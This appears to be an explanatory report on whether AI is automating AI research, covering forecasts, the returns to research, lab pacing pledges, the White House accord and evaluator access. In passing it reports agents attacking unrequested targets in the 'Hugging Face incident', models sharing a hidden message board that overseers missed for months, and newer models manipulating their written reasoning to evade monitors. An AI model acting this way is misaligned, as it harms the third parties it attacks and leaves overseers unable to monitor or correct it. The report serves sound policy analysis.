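The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute warned in November that AI progress could speed up substantially as early as 2027. Outside analysts disagree about how likely that is. Some expect AI to take over AI research within about a year and then to improve very quickly. Others expect AI to do most of the research but think progress will speed up only gradually, because chips, experiments or human judgement will hold it back. A third group doubts that anyone can tell much about the speed from the companies' figures.

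### The case for a fast feedback loop

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain that the feedback loop between better AI and faster research could be quick because a lab can put an improved model to work almost immediately, whereas new chips take years to design and manufacture. The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They expect AI to automate most AI R&D within a few years, but write that the productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion.

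METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled persuaded several forecasters that automation could happen soon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, tracks two milestones: a "superhuman AI researcher" that can take over AI research, and an AI that can do all white-collar work. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The whole group now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and puts the chance of white-collar automation before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

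Lifland moved his median by three years, largely because of one report. That is a big change, given that METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of only 1.3 times.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who publishes as thezvi, is a little more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks METR's report should have surprised people less, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months. He also worries that some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

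METR's Ajeya Cotra has said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). "Naively" here means extending a trend without allowing for anything that might slow it down. Cotra thinks the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation. In a post reproduced by thezvi, he concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. A straight line through two of Anthropic's published figures gives similar dates. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of work that Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August,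 or 5 percentage points a month. At that rate, it would reach 100% in another

(100 − 26) / 5 ≈ 15 months

That would be around November 2027. But a person still supervises the work that Claude leads, and the last tasks Claude takes over may well be the hardest. Two data points also can't show whether the trend is a straight line.

Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, also expects much faster gains within a year or two. He compares this with how AI has already automated mathematics (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

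These forecasts are not fully independent evidence. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI takeover as a small world, and several of them revised their forecasts in response to the same METR report. If METR overestimated the speed-up, many of their forecasts are too early for the same reason.

### The case for gradual gains

In the spring, Todd himself expected a more gradual acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he doubted that Claude Mythos Preview had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. He found an estimate of 1.6 times by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research more believable. Because research also needs computing power, Todd reckoned that this smaller gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

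That was too little to explain how far Mythos Preview had jumped ahead of the trend. Todd thought the jump was more likely a fluke, or the result of an unusually large training run that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. The model cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested it was also much bigger.

Todd said in advance which evidence would help settle the question, including whether the next one or two big models would also be above the trend. They were above it on Anthropic's index, where the three unreleased models that METR studied kept to the faster pace. Todd had expected existing trends to lead to an intelligence explosion in three to four years even without an acceleration. He thought an acceleration could shorten that to one or two years.

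The broader argument for gradual progress is that each improvement requires more resources than the last. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the example that ten times as much computing power might raise a model's reliability from 90% to 99%, but the next tenfold increase would raise it only to 99.9%.

This example is less discouraging than it looks. If a research task has 100 steps and an agent must get every one right, its chance of finishing is

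0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% at 99% reliability, and 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% at 99.9%

So an improvement of less than one percentage point could make the agent far more useful. Optimists also point out that labs progress through better methods as well as more chips. According to Hyperdimensional, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has estimated that better methods make individual labs about four times as efficient every year, even with people leading the research.

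The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* discusses examples such as self-driving cars, which have to fail in real conditions before their developers can fix them. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. This is a good reason to expect AI to spread slowly in many industries. It applies less well to AI research, where an agent can often change a program and see the result within minutes. The main exception is large training runs, which can take three months or more.

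John Thickstun of Cornell told the Los Angeles Times that years of attempts to have models train better models had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, replied that companies are now much closer to such leaps. If Anthropic is right that AI mostly advances by scaling something up and fixing what breaks, thousands of minor improvements might be enough without any big leaps.

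### The case against relying on company figures

Ramez Naam estimates from OpenAI's data that agents can reliably complete research tasks of only about 16 minutes. For Google, he puts the figure at about nine minutes, while extrapolating from benchmarks gives a task length 41 times as long. He finds that the original AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

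How long such a gap lasts depends on how quickly AI improves. Closing a hundredfold gap takes

log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 doublings

This takes a little over two years if the length of tasks that agents can handle doubles every four months, and more than six years if it doubles once a year. Naam's more important finding is therefore that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But five months is a short period, and OpenAI's researchers may have handed over harder tasks as the models improved.

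Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic after seeing the company's own figures for computing power. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR had much better information about Anthropic than outside economists do, though the redactions keep outsiders from checking its reasoning.

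The redactions also make METR's independence more important, because readers can't check the withheld evidence themselves. Mother Jones reports that one of the assessment's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR's updated rules would require that person to step aside. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong.

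Sceptics of the data aren't necessarily predicting slow progress, since unpublished evidence could also show a larger acceleration than the published figures. They have a stronger objection to forecasts that turn one company's index into a date for superintelligence. OpenAI's more detailed data showed only a small increase in how fast its models improved, so applying the same method to OpenAI gives a much later date.

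### Can extra researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Much of the disagreement about speed is about whether research labour can replace computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one developer's existing chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands frontier labs now employ. But these AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments.

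Suppose that agents give a lab 100 times as much research labour while its computing power for experiments stays the same. Assume that the two are equally important. If labour can partly replace computing power, for example by designing cheaper experiments, progress might rise with the square root of their product:

√(100 × 1) = 10 times faster

If labour can't replace computing power at all, and each used to account for half the time that a project took, Amdahl's law gives

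1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5) ≈ 2 times faster

The lab makes ten years of ordinary progress in one year with partial replacement, and in about five years without it. Two analysts could agree completely about what the agents can do and still produce these different forecasts.

Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. The limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. For example, if a lab has to test ideas at 1% of the size of its largest model, and that model becomes ten times bigger, the same chips can run only a tenth as many tests.

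If small experiments remain good guides to large models, the lab avoids most of this cost. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, and agents might find better ways to do so. The frontier labs could measure how often results from small models hold up in large ones, but they have little reason to publish their findings.

Training data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Models can learn from their own attempts in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but this is harder in fields such as biology.

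### Do new ideas get harder to find?

Analysts also disagree about how quickly researchers run out of easy ideas. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers. AI research would have the same problem, but its automated workforce would grow as the software improved.

Economists summarise the balance in a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*. In a simple model with full automation, doubling the efficiency of AI software also doubles the workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many agents. The next doubling of efficiency, however, needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work. The time that it takes therefore changes by a factor of

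2^(1/*r*) / 2

If the first doubling takes six months, the next two would take:

| Value of *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 8.5 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months |
| 1.9 | 4.3 months | 3.1 months |

If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if it is below 1, progress fades even though AI does all of the work. Ho and Whitfill, whom Chan and colleagues cite, used historical data on three areas of AI research and found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half.

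The calculation starts after full automation, which no lab has reached, and makes the big assumption that nothing else gets in the way. A shortage of chips, for example, could cancel the effect of a high *r*. The estimates of *r* are also very uncertain, and a fairly small error could mean that the true value is on the other side of 1.

Estimates of the possible speed-up vary accordingly. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, from 2025, cites interviews with AI researchers that suggested progress could become two to 20 times faster. It also notes that Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, one of Chan's co-authors, has raised the possibility of a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year.

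### Does research taste improve like other skills?

The AI Futures Project treats research taste as the main remaining limit on automation. For now, labs need people because they have better ideas than AI systems do and are better at choosing between ideas. If AI systems' taste improves as their coding did, this limit may disappear soon.

Todd mentions a common argument that once an AI can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks, it should be able to do so over several months. A commenter on his post disagreed, pointing out that a junior programmer who can build a large feature alone isn't automatically as good as a senior one at guiding a big project for years.

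Research taste is probably hard to train mainly because feedback is scarce. A model can attempt thousands of coding problems in a day and learn from every score, but a lab chooses only a few large projects each year and never finds out how the ones it rejected would have gone. Smaller choices, such as which experiment to run next, provide many more examples, so models' taste may improve faster for those. That fits Anthropic's tests, in which Claude could often improve on a researcher's weak decisions but rarely on strong ones.

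Epoch AI's workplace test is some of the best evidence that models still lack taste. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Epoch's staff graded the work by hand and published the results on November 17, 2026.

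In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is especially serious for automated research, because a lab that let such a model choose between projects might keep the wrong ones.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, help explain why models do better on benchmarks. They reviewed three sets of realistic office and freelance tasks and found them well defined and mostly self-contained, so even very high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. An earlier Epoch AI trial, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, used a stricter test, counting a task as complete only if the employee would want to use the result.

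Epoch's work is also fairly different from training frontier models, and a model can save a lot of time without meeting an employee's standard. If a person can correct the weakest fifth of a report in an afternoon, the model has still done most of the job. But it couldn't yet do the job alone, and the fast forecasts depend on models doing so within about a year.

### What groups of experts have said

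CSET's July 2025 workshop brought together experts with very different expectations. They agreed that companies were already using AI to speed up their research, that better measurements would be valuable, and that automated AI research could cause a major strategic surprise. They disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were and whether AI progress would speed up or level off.

The workshop report, published in January 2026, warned that new data might not settle the argument, because people would interpret it using different assumptions about how AI research works. This has partly come true. Several forecasters shifted their forecasts by years after METR published its findings, but OpenAI's data, published less than two weeks later, gave sceptics new reasons for doubt. Someone who thinks chips are the main limit can accept that agents do most of the coding and still expect progress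 to plateau.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a study from the same summer, draws on interviews with 25 experts. Twenty-three of them were willing to talk or speculate about an intelligence explosion, and treated it as something that would naturally follow once AI research was automated. The other two disliked the term. Semafor reported a stronger finding, that all but two said automation could lead to an intelligence explosion. The interviewees broadly accepted that recursive improvement was possible, but their willingness to discuss an explosion doesn't mean they predicted one.

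Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, so about one in seven took part. They found seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. The study is therefore a good source of arguments, but it doesn't reliably show what share of AI researchers hold them.

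It found that academics were clearly more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier labs, who made up 11 of the 25 if former employees are included. Lab researchers might be better informed because they see unreleased models, but they also work among people who expect rapid progress, and they often have a financial stake in it.

Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the best research models for their own use. The reason they cited most often was to avoid helping competitors, followed by a shortage of computing power. This prediction has been fairly accurate so far, since the clearest evidence of acceleration at Anthropic came from models the public couldn't use.

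In a more recent paper, from October 2026, RAND found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda, which counts against claims that AI research is already fully automated. Sarma and colleagues also warn that research agents have an insider's access to a lab's code, data and models. An attacker who took over one could subtly influence later models, whether or not progress speeds up.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

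The AI Futures Project's original scenario predicted that agents would improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario then had coding agents substantially speeding up AI research in 2027, AI passing the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arriving by early 2028.

If METR is right about Anthropic, the speed-up from AI is about five months ahead of this scenario. Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like the recent one at only about 4%. But on Naam's measure of real tasks, AI is far behind the scenario. Both comparisons can be correct if agents greatly speed up research by doing many short tasks under supervision. In that case, the scenario was roughly right about the pace of progress at one company but wrong about how agents would produce it. Its boldest predictions are about 2027 and 2028, so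 nobody can score them yet.

People take the scenario seriously partly because of Kokotajlo's earlier record. In a 2021 blog post he predicted the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write AI 2027, judged most of it right by 2025. The exceptions included a wave of AI propaganda that didn't happen.

More cautious analysts have tended to underestimate AI progress. Greenblatt had forecast that AI would speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), Cotra published a post in March called "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)" because predictions from January were already proving too low.

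In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in a post called "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it". The public and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, were the furthest off. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the total was $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, would reach 32% by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

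Company leaders were the exception, and were slightly too optimistic. Given that record, OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028 might slip, but it would be unwise to dismiss it. However, the easiest forecasts to score are about revenue and benchmarks, and a benchmark like FrontierMath has answers that a computer can check. A forecaster who underestimated progress on those tests could still expect AI to choose good research projects sooner than it will.

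## Calls to slow down, and what companies and governments have agreed

Some of the people who expect AI research to be automated soonest lead the companies working to automate it. During 2026, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that AI capabilities may have to improve more slowly so that safety work can keep up. They call this pacing. Both companies kept releasing stronger models in the same months.

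### Why no company wants to stop alone

Anthropic once promised not to train a new model until it could guarantee adequate safeguards for it. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, defended the change by saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors continued (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The new framework commits the company to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

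Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or race, and value the outcomes like this, with Lab A's score first:

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lab A gains a point by racing, whether or not Lab B races. Lab B reasons the same way, so both race and score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each if neither had raced.

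A lot depends on the payoff of 4 for racing alone. If the labs' leaders thought that racing alone was dangerous enough to be worth only 2, each lab would prefer to slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Inspections could then solve much of the problem. With a payoff of 4, inspections would also need penalties, because each lab would still gain by cheating.

The table also leaves out how one lab's speed affects the other's. A leading lab shows its rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry, so if it slowed down, they might too. Anthropic's chief executive concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that being ahead lets Anthropic pull others towards better safety practices but "also accelerates the field".

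The companies' behaviour in 2026 gives each side some support. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. By August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its own Astra model might have reached the most serious level of that ability, so Anthropic's restraint evidently didn't delay OpenAI for long. But Anthropic had restricted only the release of Mythos and kept developing new models, which left OpenAI with good reason to hurry.

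Short pauses have proved practical. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the July incident and still released GPT-6 Astra in September. Restraint can also spread between companies, since OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators soon after Anthropic did. But admitting evaluators costs a company much less than halting a training run, and no frontier lab has tried stopping for a year.

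### From a conditional pause to pacing

On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause. It would support a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop under the same conditions. That requirement is demanding, and Anthropic could endorse it without expecting to stop soon. The company had filed confidential paperwork for a share listing a week earlier, and Nolan reports that some observers suspected it of trying to generate interest.

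On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of a slowdown rather than a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

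The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early count in which 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google had signed, based on LinkedIn figures for the size of each company. The letter is better evidence of senior researchers' views than of the whole workforce's. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the wording.

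Pachocki (2026) went further on September 6 in *An Alien Mind*, which describes modern AI as an intellect that people don't fully understand. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards. According to the Indian Express article *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*, he wanted those standards to be mandatory and enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

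His main practical worry is that monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable, because newer models can manipulate that reasoning or complete complex tasks without writing any.

Pachocki also argued for continuing, saying that the world will need much smarter models to defend against dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this argument circular. It is at least incomplete, because a defender needs a stronger model mainly when somebody else may build a dangerous one, so the argument is much weaker if everyone slows down together.

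Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on September 12. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI. His second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

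He thought calls to slow down in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Current models are far more informative, and he believes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
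3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Altman agreed with the essay and said OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Musk later said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would help against misuse by customers but would do little about RSI, because an unreleased model can still work on its successor.

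President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His administration had nevertheless delayed several models. Over the summer, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. Those measures restricted who could use the models but did not restrict the companies' research.

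### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. By signing, Zuckerberg and Huang accepted outside audits, a much smaller step than supporting a slowdown.

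The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
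3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or how much research it may hand to agents. An external auditor who visits once a year could satisfy the third layer, whereas Amodei had asked for evaluators who work inside the company all the time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a government auditor or a common method of testing.

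The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It may still have some legal force. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that mislead the public, might be able to punish a signatory for breaking a public promise. Such a case would be much easier to bring against a company that appointed no auditor than against one that appointed a lenient auditor. The accord's text leaves open whether the commitments could later become law.

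### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluator, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
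|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's consent. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture could matter for safety, because a change in architecture can affect how much of a model's reasoning people can read.

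Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But banks can't choose or dismiss their supervisors, who can order changes, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which has no power to stop a training run. METR exerts pressure mainly through publicity, as it did in November when it reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

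CNA also carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes both companies' commitments but thinks neither has delivered the full employee-like access it promised.

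### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

Governments other than the United States have also sought commitments from the companies. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise to support outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

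OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the call, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Nearly all frontier models come from those two countries, so the signatories can't coordinate a slowdown without them. The shared alerts could still be useful. OpenAI took days to connect its agents' break-in at Hugging Face to its own tests, and alerts might help other companies recognise a similar attack sooner.

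UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader proposal on November 23, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on December 31, so a successor will have to carry the proposal forward. No country has yet taken on any obligation because of it.

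### Preparing before anyone slows down

The main argument for preparing early is that there may be little time later. If full automation led to the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues consider possible in their paper on intelligence explosions, governments would struggle to negotiate a treaty and build the means to check compliance in time. Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz are among the paper's co-authors. Their involvement suggests that some senior researchers at competing companies see the same danger, but it doesn't commit the companies to anything.

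The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is less sure that pacing would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues therefore favour measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated research proved harmless. They want more transparency, more technical expertise in government, better ways to verify agreements and stronger defences against AI-driven disruption. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, to gain time and have more leverage in negotiations.

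One proposal, if pacing became necessary, is to set a threshold for dangerous research automation and give companies that crossed it incentives to move resources to safer work. A lab might move chips from agents that improve training methods to testing safeguards or serving customers. In August, most of the chips that OpenAI took off Astra-class work went to other models, which suggests that such a rule would have to specify where the resources go.

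Fist and colleagues would leave most technical disclosure voluntary but want Congress to require transparency about risk management and incidents. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models used internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Another, the AI Incident Reporting Act, covers internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up or automate AI research. Together, the bills would give the federal government some of the information about research automation that its current testing agreements don't provide.

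### What would trigger a slowdown?

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, sets out how a threshold could work. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers pause related work when they learn of the failure. They resume only after the danger has been analysed and they have met agreed safety standards. The scheme depends on tests that detect the danger before it does harm, and on every developer reporting its failures.

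Computing power would be the easiest quantity to limit, because an inspector can count chips. But better methods get more out of the same chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in the example in Anthropic's safety framework, a fixed cap would allow training runs worth

3² = 9

times as much after two years. Amodei prefers capability thresholds. Under his November proposal, a qualified agency could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain levels without matching improvements in safety. He hasn't suggested values for those levels, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

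AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also defines pacing by capability, as controlling when AI above a specified level appears in a given country or worldwide. A threshold for research automation could use the share of work that AI leads or the speed-up that it causes, but both are hard to measure. Anthropic puts the share at 26%, with Claude doing most of the rating, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up at Anthropic of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the legal limit were 2 times, in the middle of that range, a company and its regulator could argue for months about whether the company had exceeded it.

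*AI breakout time* (2026) takes its approach from the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Regulators could similarly stop AI development at a safe distance from a dangerous capability, but automation shortens the time needed to cover that distance. If a lab is a year from the dangerous level at today's pace and its agents double that pace, it is six months away, even though its models are no more capable.

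### Why rivals can't easily check each other

A company that slows down needs to know that its rivals have slowed down too. It can't learn much from their public releases, because rivals may keep their strongest models for internal use. An inspector couldn't tell what a data centre was being used for by counting its chips, since the same chips can train a new model, run research agents or answer customers' questions. Research agents can also find better training methods through many small experiments that are hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

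Inspectors could read the code, logs and experiment records, but these contain the methods a company most wants to protect. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, even though METR isn't a competitor. Google would have even more reason to refuse access if the inspectors came from OpenAI, and an American lab would be very unlikely to open its logs to Chinese officials. Fist and colleagues therefore want the government to speed up work on verification technology for parties that don't trust each other. Ideally, this technology would let an inspector confirm that a lab had kept to a limit without learning how its models work.

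Companies can also miss what happens on their own systems. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* recounts that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company detected this only after the Hugging Face incident. A lab could therefore report in good faith that it was complying when it was not.

### Anthropic's speed limit

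In an essay of November 30, Amodei proposes a law for frontier companies, including a speed limit on self-improvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could use a much more capable new model only for safety work, not to develop the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend this period. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once RSI takes off. The waits would then add up to

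6 × 14 = 84 days under Anthropic's rule, and 6 × 60 = 360 to 6 × 90 = 540 days under the proposed law

The legal version comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September, but the voluntary one adds less than three months. Both totals are upper limits, because older models can continue the research during each wait.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to add more than 100. Amodei describes these measures as experiments and not permanent commitments. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice its old pace and the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, its average pace over a year would still be

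2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.8

times the old one. In reality the company can keep improving its existing models in the meantime, so the effect on capabilities is probably smaller. The delay may be more valuable as a precedent, if another lab matches it.

### Would pacing protect incumbents or help China?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", or using safety rules to hold back its rivals. Anthropic rejects this. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so it would burden Anthropic more than a start-up. The risk of protecting incumbents depends more on how a limit works. If regulators froze every company at its current level, the leaders would stay ahead until the freeze ended. *AI breakout time* also considers letting the others catch up, which would be fairer but would give more companies equally powerful models.

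Agreements among the companies raise a similar problem. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may break competition law, which is one reason Amodei wants government support for the second step of his plan. The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so smaller developers could have to follow rules that their largest competitors wrote.

The objection about China is stronger for long delays than for short ones. Chinese models appear to trail American ones by two to several months, so a six-week delay would erase part of the lead, and a year of mandatory waits could erase all of it. The US would lose less of its lead if Chinese labs depend on American models for methods and training data, because they would then slow down too. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to make this problem manageable.

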